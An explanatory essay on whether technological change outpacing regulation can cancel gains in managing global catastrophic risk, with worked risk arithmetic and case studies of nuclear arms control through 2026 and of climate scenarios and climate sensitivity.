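# Whether technological disruption that outpaces regulation can outweigh gains in managing global catastrophic risk

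## What it means for new technology to outweigh gains in risk management

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered epidemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Treaties, policy and science have reduced some of these dangers over the past forty years. Meanwhile, new technology has created or enlarged others, often before any enforceable rule covered them. Whether the new dangers can outweigh the gains depends on what one counts in the total risk and how one compares that total across time.

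Technology can help manage catastrophic risk as well as add to it. Vaccines, cheap solar panels and the satellites that verify arms treaties are examples of inventions that help. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the cumulative effect of invention so far "overwhelmingly positive". The philosopher Toby Ord similarly told the interviewer Andy Fitch that life expectancy and income have kept growing despite the dangers of new technology. But Ord thinks nobody knows how bad the rare disasters are, because there have been too few generations of technological progress to show what a once-a-century event looks like.

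*Existential risk and rapid technological change*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), states that the risks of emerging technologies were often small beside their benefits and that this is "no longer the case". This claim is much stronger than Ord's, since he does not hold that new technologies are bad on balance. Weighing risks against benefits is also a different question from the one about catastrophic risk alone, because an invention can enrich everybody and still make a catastrophe more likely.

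### How bad and how likely

Definitions of global catastrophic risk differ mainly in how much harm they require. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for UNDRR, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the loss of 10% of the world's population, or a change in humanity's course, with recovery still possible. They acknowledge that the 10% figure is arbitrary and mention another proposal of 25%. They estimate that Covid-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1% of humanity, so a catastrophe that met their 10% threshold would kill about a hundred times as many people. Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation" is the death of 15% of the population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The US Congress set no numerical threshold in its 2022 statutory definition.

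Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or, in wider definitions, a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Stauffer and colleagues count extinction and the irreversible collapse of society. Ord adds a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. An estimate made under one definition does not apply under another, and people who quote these estimates often don't say which one they mean.

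The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at any time within a stated period. If the hazard rate stays at h per year, the cumulative risk over T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year therefore gives a cumulative risk of 9.5% over a century.

"Outweigh" can mean at least three things. Total risk may be higher today than at some earlier date. It may be rising, whatever its level. Or cumulative risk over a long period may be higher than if the old dangers had stayed the same and no new ones had appeared.

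Risk can be lower than it was at its peak and still be rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard rate peaked at 0.10% a year, that treaties cut it to 0.04%, and that new technology now raises it by 0.002 percentage points every year. Over the next 30 years the cumulative risk is 2.1%, against 3.0% if the hazard rate had stayed at its peak. Over 100 years it is 13.2%, against 9.5%. The two totals cross after about 60 years, so whether technology has outweighed the gains depends on how far ahead one looks. It also depends on the baseline, since a world safer than that of 1986 may be far more dangerous than that of 1930, when nobody could have started a nuclear war.

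### Adding risks together

To combine several independent risks over the same period, multiply the chances of escaping each one and subtract the result from 1:

R = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)...(1 − rn)

Take three invented risks of 2%, 1% and 1%. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9605, so the total risk is 3.95%. Now suppose that policy halves all three. The total falls to 1.99%. The break-even point is the size of new risk at which it exactly cancels that gain, and here it is the x that solves (1 − x) × 0.9801 = 0.9605, which is 2.0%. One newcomer as large as the biggest of the old risks undoes a halving of everything on the list. (For risks this small the formula is close to plain addition, which is why the break-even point nearly equals the gain.)

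The new technology's risk, x, is usually the least certain number in the sum. Researchers can study eighty years of near misses with nuclear weapons, but a new technology may have no record at all. If experts place the new risk between 0.5% and 5%, the total lies between 2.5% and 6.9%, and nobody can tell whether the new risk outweighs the gain. This is called deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

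The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, but real risks are not. If the three original risks could never coincide, the total would be 4%. If they could strike only in the same circumstances, such as during a single major war, it might be as low as 2%, the size of the largest. Halving all three would then bring the total from 2% to 1%, and a new independent risk of only 1.0% would cancel the gain.

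Linkage through causes matters more, I think it is fair to say, than these bounds suggest.

A technology that caused no catastrophe itself would still cancel the gain if it pushed the three halved risks back to their old values. Ord calls such influences risk factors and gives great-power war as the main example. Ord told Fitch that ruling out such a war might remove a tenth of the century's existential risk. Stauffer and colleagues similarly treat climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards.

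The formula also leaves out severity, since it counts catastrophes rather than victims. Suppose policy removes a 2% chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people, while a new technology brings a 0.1% chance of one that would kill all eight billion. Disasters become less likely, but expected deaths rise, because the policy prevents 200,000 deaths on average and the technology adds eight million. Expected deaths would break even if the chance of extinction were 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The break-even point is lower still for anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. A tally limited to disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity would miss the policy's gain entirely, since ten million deaths is far below that threshold.

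### Why rules arrive late

Regulatory lag, often called the pacing problem in the literature, is the time between when a technology can first cause a harm and when enforceable rules cover that harm. If a new technology adds a hazard of 0.2% a year until rules remove it, a ten-year lag adds a cumulative risk of 2.0%, which is the break-even figure from the example of the three halved risks. A three-year lag adds 0.6%.

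Slow lawmaking is the most familiar cause. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts, which leave some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains how regulation ossifies in US agencies. A new rule has to pass cost-benefit analysis, environmental assessment and executive review, and then survive lawsuits. Agency lawyers therefore draft with future judges in mind, and agencies increasingly rely on informal guidance instead of rulemaking.

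Existing statutes can also fit new technology poorly. Dickinson gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at people who broke into government computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any computer on the internet. Once computers were common at work, prosecutors could read the act as making it a crime to check private email there against an employer's policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021.

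Missing information is a second cause, and a more defensible one. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* points out that regulators would waste enormous effort if they wrote rules for every new technology that then failed to catch on, and that early rules tend to cover too much or too little, so some waiting is sensible. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots and jobs rather than catastrophes, but the distinction between delay in seeing a change and delay in responding to it applies here too. A regulator may act promptly on every case it sees and still lag badly because it sees so few. Liu also does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as the end of a lag.

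Competition between states also discourages regulation, because a government that restricts its own companies or armed forces immediately puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Even where everyone would gain from an agreement, Bostrom notes, it takes time to explain the need, negotiate terms and build institutions, and holdouts can delay the result for decades. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. The time between a danger becoming clear and safeguards being needed could be far shorter than the Cold War. Bostrom adds that safeguards could even be needed before the danger is clear.

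Researchers disagree about how general this lag is. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study that questioned experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, and thought this very undesirable. The same study cites researchers who doubt that law always trails technology, because the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act use technology-neutral wording that can cover later inventions. Dickinson is less sure that such wording lasts. The US Copyright Act of 1976 was deliberately technology-neutral, but home video recorders soon led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

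Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly stop trying to keep up with technology. Fraud carried out by a machine is still fraud, and courts can apply old principles of liability to new harms case by case. This is a serious argument for harms such as defamation and deepfakes, and it means that existing law may cover a harm even if no AI statute does. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because liability makes somebody pay after the damage, and no company could pay for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Ord makes the related point that societies learn to govern by trial and error, which an existential catastrophe does not allow.

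### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic statement of the information problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) and complain that scholars cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his thought.

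Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. A system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge about similar decisions can help a society avoid big mistakes before it knows much about a particular technology.

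AI fits the dilemma fairly well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites earlier work finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* observes that the pacing problem makes this worse, because legislators who wait for evidence then need further years to act on it. Collingridge's remedies help most where harm builds up gradually and someone remains to correct the mistake. If a technology's first serious accident could be global, control may be useful only early on, when little is known about the technology's effects.

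### State risk and transition risk

Faster technological change does not always increase risk. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, so total exposure grows with time. A transition risk comes from a change itself, such as the arrival of a new technology, however long the change takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* (step risk is another name for transition risk) traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It illustrates state risk with asteroids, since the chance that one of a certain size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that it does so by 2029 if no one tries to deflect it. It gives AI as the clearest example of a transition risk.

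The distinction between state risk and transition risk changes what counts as outweighing. Suppose a technology would permanently end a constant state risk of 0.1% a year but carries a one-off transition risk of 5%. In the year it arrives, it raises the risk from 0.1% to about 5%. Over a century, however, it lowers the cumulative risk from about 9.5% to 5%, and it breaks even after a little over fifty years. Waiting ten years to prepare would add about 1% in state risk, so the delay lowers total risk only if the preparation brings the transition risk below about 4%.

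All of this assumes that the change ends the old danger and adds no lasting one. But the invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that created a state risk, which has now lasted eighty years. The EA Forum associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, but this association is loose, since nuclear arsenals are a state risk created by humans.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

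In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, so drawing one could outweigh any gains in risk management. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

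The main illustration is an alternate history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the alternate history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could keep the method secret for long or remove the materials, and cities would be destroyed even if only a few people in each million wanted to do it.

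The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary widely enough that a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

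Besides the vulnerability created by technologies that make mass destruction easy, Bostrom describes technologies that reward whichever great power strikes first, and technologies that give millions of people a small private benefit from an action that ruins everyone if enough of them take it. Where mass destruction is easy, halving the number of people willing to cause it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, and with the most powerful weapons, one remaining person willing to use them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

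Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A long record of managing risks successfully is little evidence about whether the next technology will be a "black ball", one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and a single black ball would cancel every earlier gain.

Critics have mostly objected to Bostrom's remedy. He argues that stabilising a vulnerable world in general would require extremely effective preventive policing by states and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that streams video and sound to software looking for suspicious acts, at a cost of perhaps $140 per person a year.

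*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, makes the main liberal objection, arguing that a world state with total surveillance would itself be a catastrophic risk because governments have carried out or caused many of the deadliest events in history. Such a state would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back any invention that threatened its power, and build dangerous weapons for its own use. The essay also argues that open societies offer protection, because better vaccines and protective equipment can neutralize a biological threat, and faster, more widespread research finds such defenses sooner.

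The first half of this objection is strong, and Bostrom concedes a good part of it. His paper lists despotism, enforced conformity and a "single point of failure" among the dangers of his own remedy. Replying to a commenter, the essay's author accepted that Bostrom offers one reason in favour of surveillance, not an overall verdict. The argument from antidotes is weaker because it works only if every black ball has an antidote that arrives in time, and Bostrom doubts that nuclear weapons have one.

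Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression may produce the people Bostrom fears. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the violence of the Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is thin evidence for it, and it would mean that surveillance increases one of the risks it is meant to reduce. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people know roughly which ones are black balls before anyone develops them.

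### Differential technological development

Bostrom's more modest proposal, differential technological development, also requires some foresight of that kind. The principle, which he first set out in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against existential risks from nature or from other technologies. It does not depend on stopping any technology permanently, because the order of arrival can matter even if every possible technology will arrive eventually. For example, a vaccine platform is more useful if it exists before an engineered virus than if it follows five years later.

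Bostrom argues, for example, that researchers should not work on laser isotope separation, which could make weapons-grade uranium cheaper to produce, and should hesitate to speed up the development of DNA synthesis machines. He thinks they should push ahead with disease outbreak monitoring and methods of detecting secret weapons programmes. The aim is to lower existing risks faster than new ones appear, and to shorten the time during which a danger has no safeguard.

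Sorting the technologies is difficult because many are dual-use, meaning that people can use the same tool to protect or harm others. DNA synthesis, for example, is useful to vaccine makers and to anyone who wants to build a pathogen. Bostrom cites Collingridge on this difficulty, and accepts that the principle offers no solution where destruction has a permanent advantage over defence. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds the problem of compliance.

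The essay argues that firms that want to fuel power stations are the most likely to obey an international ban on laser enrichment, while a government set on building a bomb would carry on.

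## Nuclear arms control from the 1986 peak to the end of New START

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. No other catastrophic risk has had such a large and measurable reduction. The totals are estimates because most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their arsenals. In the table, the military stockpile means warheads that armed forces hold for use, and the total adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

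| Country | Military stockpile, 2026 | Total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

### What produced the fall

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which they signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. A few months later, with the Soviet Union breaking up and control of its weapons in doubt, presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised, without a treaty, to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine then sent the Soviet warheads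 on their territory to Russia, and the United States helped pay to dismantle missiles and submarines across the former Soviet Union.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of the fall in warheads happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to recent agreements like New START.

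None of these treaties required either side to destroy a warhead. They limited missiles, launchers and bombers, along with the warheads counted as deployed on them, and the two governments dismantled their surplus warheads because they no longer wanted them. The end of the Cold War therefore contributed at least as much to the cuts as the treaties, which made the cuts predictable and let each side check on the other. Because these gains depended so much on good relations, they are easy to lose when relations worsen.

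### What fewer warheads change

A nuclear war today would probably do less damage than one in 1986, but not 83% less, because Cold War planners aimed several warheads at many targets. The last ten thousand warheads therefore added far less destruction than the first thousand. Russia and the United States still deploy roughly 1,700 to 1,800 long-range warheads each, enough to destroy all of the other's large cities. Soot from burning cities could also darken the sky and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this, and the amount largely determines whether a war between smaller nuclear powers could kill a tenth of humanity.

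The chance of a war starting is much less closely related to the number of warheads. India and Pakistan own about 3% of the world's total, yet they fought for 88 hours in May 2025. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Very deep cuts could even make war more likely in some circumstances, because a small force is easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Arms control reduces the chance of war mainly through inspections and data exchanges, which give each side less reason to plan for the worst.

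How much smaller arsenals reduce the risk of an accident depends on the kind of accident. The chance that someone drops, loses or steals a warhead should fall roughly in line with the number that armed forces store and move. The risk of a launch in response to a false alarm depends instead on warning systems and on how many missiles are ready to fire. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The same false alarm could have occurred with a tenth of the warheads. About 2,100 warheads remain on high alert today.

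### The build-up and the end of New START

The world total of nuclear weapons is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number of usable weapons is rising. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the military stockpile grew in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the increase at roughly 130 warheads, though part of this came from a reassessment of Russian forces. About 2,400 retired warheads remain, and SIPRI expects new deployments to overtake dismantlement in the coming years.

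China's arsenal is growing fastest. It grew from about 600 to about 620 warheads during 2025, and US officials expect it to exceed 1,000 by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. China has many more launchers than missiles to fill them. SIPRI writes that China has loaded "hundreds" of missiles into three new silo fields, while Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment of "more than 100". They estimate that China keeps at most 34 warheads on deployed forces and stores the rest separately.

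All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads, and President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026. North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 30 more warheads. But the Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, will cost about 81% more than planned, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. The large increase in short-range Russian warheads that US officials predicted in 2020 has not happened.

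New START expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two countries last exchanged full totals for September 2022. President Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) states that President Trump turned the offer down, whereas Lewis (2026) writes in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally answered it. No legal limit remains on the two largest arsenals.

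Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months after New START expired. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

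Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains two sentences on the subject. The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody should ever fight one, and they promised talks on lowering nuclear risks. The three countries had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, together with Britain and France. The declaration set no timetable, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted. China has consistently rejected three-way cuts on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, and as of December there were still no negotiations.

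Even so, the end of the treaty has not yet produced a sudden jump in weapons. Lewis puts the last known totals of deployed long-range missiles and bombers at 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, and estimates about 492 for China. All three could promise to stay below the old limit of 700 without dismantling anything, and the launchers could be counted by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Such a pledge would gain time but leave warheads uncapped, so Russia and the United States could both put more warheads on the missiles they already have.

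The people who track these arsenals have lost funding as well as data. The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear policy work in the United States, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. The loss of funding matters more now than it would have ten years ago because, with treaty declarations gone and Britain and France no longer publishing their numbers, the public relies heavily on a few independent researchers. Private foundations pay for the Federation of American Scientists' warhead count.

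### Missile defence and AI in nuclear command

Missile defence can make war more likely because it helps the side that strikes first much more than the side that waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 600 warheads and its rival can intercept 50. If the country launches all 600, 550 get through. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 90% of them, only 60 survive to retaliate, and 10 get through. The country can respond by building more warheads, or by planning to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, which leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm.

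This fear has influenced weapons programmes. Putin presented Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, and North Korea is testing manoeuvrable missiles meant to evade them. The United States is planning Golden Dome, a national missile-defence system with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A small system could still save a city from one missile launched by mistake, or from a handful launched by North Korea, but Russia and China cannot be sure an American system will stay small.

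American plans are hard to interpret on this point. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would reportedly put less weight on destroying or intercepting an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that has long driven arms racing, and more on tactical weapons and limited nuclear strikes. The first change might slow the build-up of long-range weapons, but the second could make the United States rely more on threats to start a nuclear war.

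AI could add to the danger even without authority to launch weapons. Warning systems that use it might mistake an unusual pattern for an attack, or an adversary might feed them false data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, some of them former military officials, fear hasty or misguided launch decisions as a result. Better analysis of satellite images might also help an attacker find mobile missiles, which would put the same pressure on their owner as missile defence does. An officer with five minutes to judge an AI assessment labelled high-confidence may have little basis for overruling it, even if the rules require a human decision.

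The extent of AI's use in nuclear command is uncertain. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many nuclear command systems, but that analysts assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to check. AI could also reduce the risk if it helped identify false alarms sooner.

States have agreed on very little about the use of AI in nuclear command and control. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not address the warnings and analysis that lead up to it. The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the UN record of the vote, the resolution demanded human control and oversight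 of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A vote against the resolution does not mean that a government intends to automate a launch. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so there is still no enforceable international rule on AI in nuclear command. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention the subject.

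### Technology or rivalry

Technology outrunning the rules does not explain the timing of the reversal well. Warhead numbers fell fastest in the 1990s, while computers, satellites and missile guidance were all improving rapidly. The usable stockpile began to rise again in 2017, years before Golden Dome or the current generation of AI. China's build-up consists largely of missiles in silos, which the United States and the Soviet Union already had in the 1960s. No invention made New START unworkable. Its rules covered the weapons, but the parties let the treaty expire during the war in Ukraine and a growing contest between Washington and Beijing.

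The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the statement issued with its latest Doomsday Clock setting, likewise cites Golden Dome and China's growing arsenal as signs of competition among the major powers. SIPRI's director gives technology a larger role, listing advances in weapons alongside the breakdown of arms control and geopolitical tension.

Missile defence is the best case for technology as a cause. The United States left the treaty that restricted it in 2002, when relations with Russia were fairly good, and the prospect of better interceptors gave Russia and China a reason to build more weapons even if they expected no war. But a state worries about another's interceptors mainly because it sees the other as a possible enemy. Britain, a US ally, is not planning additional warheads to get past Golden Dome. Rivalry therefore looks like the main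 cause, with technology making it more expensive and more dangerous. Lewis describes how this could continue, with the growth of China's arsenal pushing the United States to load more warheads and later build more launchers, which in turn puts pressure on Russia.

AI in nuclear command is a much better example of regulatory lag, because governments are adopting it before any binding rule exists. It may become the more important cause in future, but it does not explain why arsenals are growing now.

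### How likely a nuclear war is

Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to above 80%. The political scientist John Mueller is towards the low end and has long argued that fears of nuclear war are greatly exaggerated. The engineer Martin Hellman has put the risk at around 1% a year, which comes to 63% over a hundred years. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of nuclear war, because a single detonation in a regional war is much more likely than a full exchange between Russia and the United States. Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is lower still because it covers only existential catastrophe from nuclear war. But much of the spread comes from real disagreement about how close past crises came to disaster and how often to expect new ones.

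The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only mild evidence against a cumulative risk of 80% over a century. That risk corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.6% a year, which would give a 28% chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war. The absence is stronger evidence against a rate of 4% or 5% a year, but it gives no basis for choosing among low rates. These figures assume a constant rate, though the rate has surely changed with the politics of the time.

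This uncertainty makes it very hard to tell whether the reversal has cancelled the gain. Suppose the cuts since 1986 halved the number of people a nuclear war would kill. Expected deaths per year would then be lower than in 1986 unless the annual chance of war had at least doubled, for example from 0.5% to 1%. Eighty years without nuclear war would be unsurprising at either rate, since the chance of it is 67% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher.

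## Climate policy and the chance of extreme warming

Nuclear arsenals shrank for decades, though nobody could measure the chance of war. The harm people suffer from climate change has grown, but the hottest outcomes scientists feared for 2100 have become much less likely.

Climate risk depends on how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much damage the warming does. In his 2020 book, Ord put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the main existential risks had changed since the book, he reports good news about emissions and warming, but none about damage.

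### Emissions and RCP 8.5

Climate modellers work from scenarios of future emissions. The best-known set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), dates from around 2011 and originally had four scenarios, numbered by how much extra heat greenhouse gases would trap in 2100. In the highest, RCP 8.5, carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions triple by 2100, coal use grows fivefold, and the world becomes about 4.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. Many of the most severe climate predictions are based on this scenario.

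RCP 8.5 was never the most likely future. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers picked it from around the 90th percentile of baseline scenarios, which assume governments make no further effort on climate. People came to treat it as "business as usual" partly because the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them communicated badly. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world has enough recoverable coal for the scenario to happen.

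Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the scenarios that will replace the old ones in the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They consider emissions as high as those of RCP 8.5 to have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. But they call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

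The medium scenario assumes roughly current policies. Hausfather and colleagues found that an early version of it led to median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.7°C. For the high scenario, in which governments roll back existing policies and clean technology improves more slowly, they found warming of about 3.3°C, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C.

Actual emissions have not clearly started to fall. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints much of the summary of the latest annual assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), puts the world's 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. That is 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion. CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose again, but a drop in emissions from land use, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset the increase. Growth in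 total emissions has slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since.

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries also carry out their pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and 2.1°C if they meet their looser net-zero targets as well. Jendrischik (2026), in *Ein Grad trennt die Welt vom besten Klimapfad*, points out that under current policies warming has a 66% chance of staying below 2.8°C and a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C, so 2.8°C is not an upper limit. UNEP's 2.8°C is therefore a milder forecast than the medium scenario's 2.8°C, which warming has an even chance of exceeding.

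Some researchers expect less warming. Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, kept only the scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy projections. The median warming in these scenarios is 2.1°C, and none has a central estimate above 3°C. The difference between 2.1 and 2.8°C matters a great deal for harvests and coastlines, but both figures are far below the 4.5°C projected under RCP 8.5.

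All of these projections end in 2100, but warming continues until net CO2 emissions reach zero. Hausfather and colleagues put the medium scenario at about 3.7°C by 2150. In the high scenario, warming eventually reaches roughly what RCP 8.5 would have brought. Part of the danger has therefore moved into the next century, which gives people more time to prevent it.

### Climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric CO2 doubled from its pre-industrial level. If nothing else changed, the doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change too. These feedbacks increase the total warming and make it hard to estimate.

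Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so for a sensitivity S and a concentration C that started at C0, the eventual warming is roughly

ΔT = S × log2(C / C0)

For decades the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C, little changed since scientists first proposed it in 1979. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. Ord explains that much of the existential risk came from that chance. In its latest assessment the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C.

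The table applies the formula to the ends of the old and new ranges. The figures are for long-run warming from CO2 alone. Temperatures in 2100 would be lower because the oceans take centuries to warm fully.

| CO2 concentration | S = 1.5°C (old low end) | S = 2.5°C (new low end) | S = 4°C (new high end) | S = 4.5°C (old high end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times pre-industrial | 1.5°C | 2.5°C | 4.0°C | 4.5°C |
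| 2.5 times | 2.0°C | 3.3°C | 5.3°C | 5.9°C |
| 3 times | 2.4°C | 4.0°C | 6.3°C | 7.1°C |

If CO2 tripled, the narrower range would lower the high-end warming estimate from 7.1 to 6.3°C. Holding CO2 to a doubling would lower it to 4.5°C, even under the old range. In this example, emissions matter considerably more than the new evidence.

The low end of the range also rose by a full degree, so the IPCC has ruled out some of the mildest futures along with some of the worst. Ord calls this a mixed blessing. The narrower range is good news for anyone worried mainly about extreme warming, but it does not mean the typical outcome will be milder.

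### Reducing a risk and learning that it was smaller

Scientists found evidence that the climate was less likely than they had thought to be very sensitive to carbon, so the danger had been smaller all along. Ord contrasts this with emissions, where human action lowered the risk.

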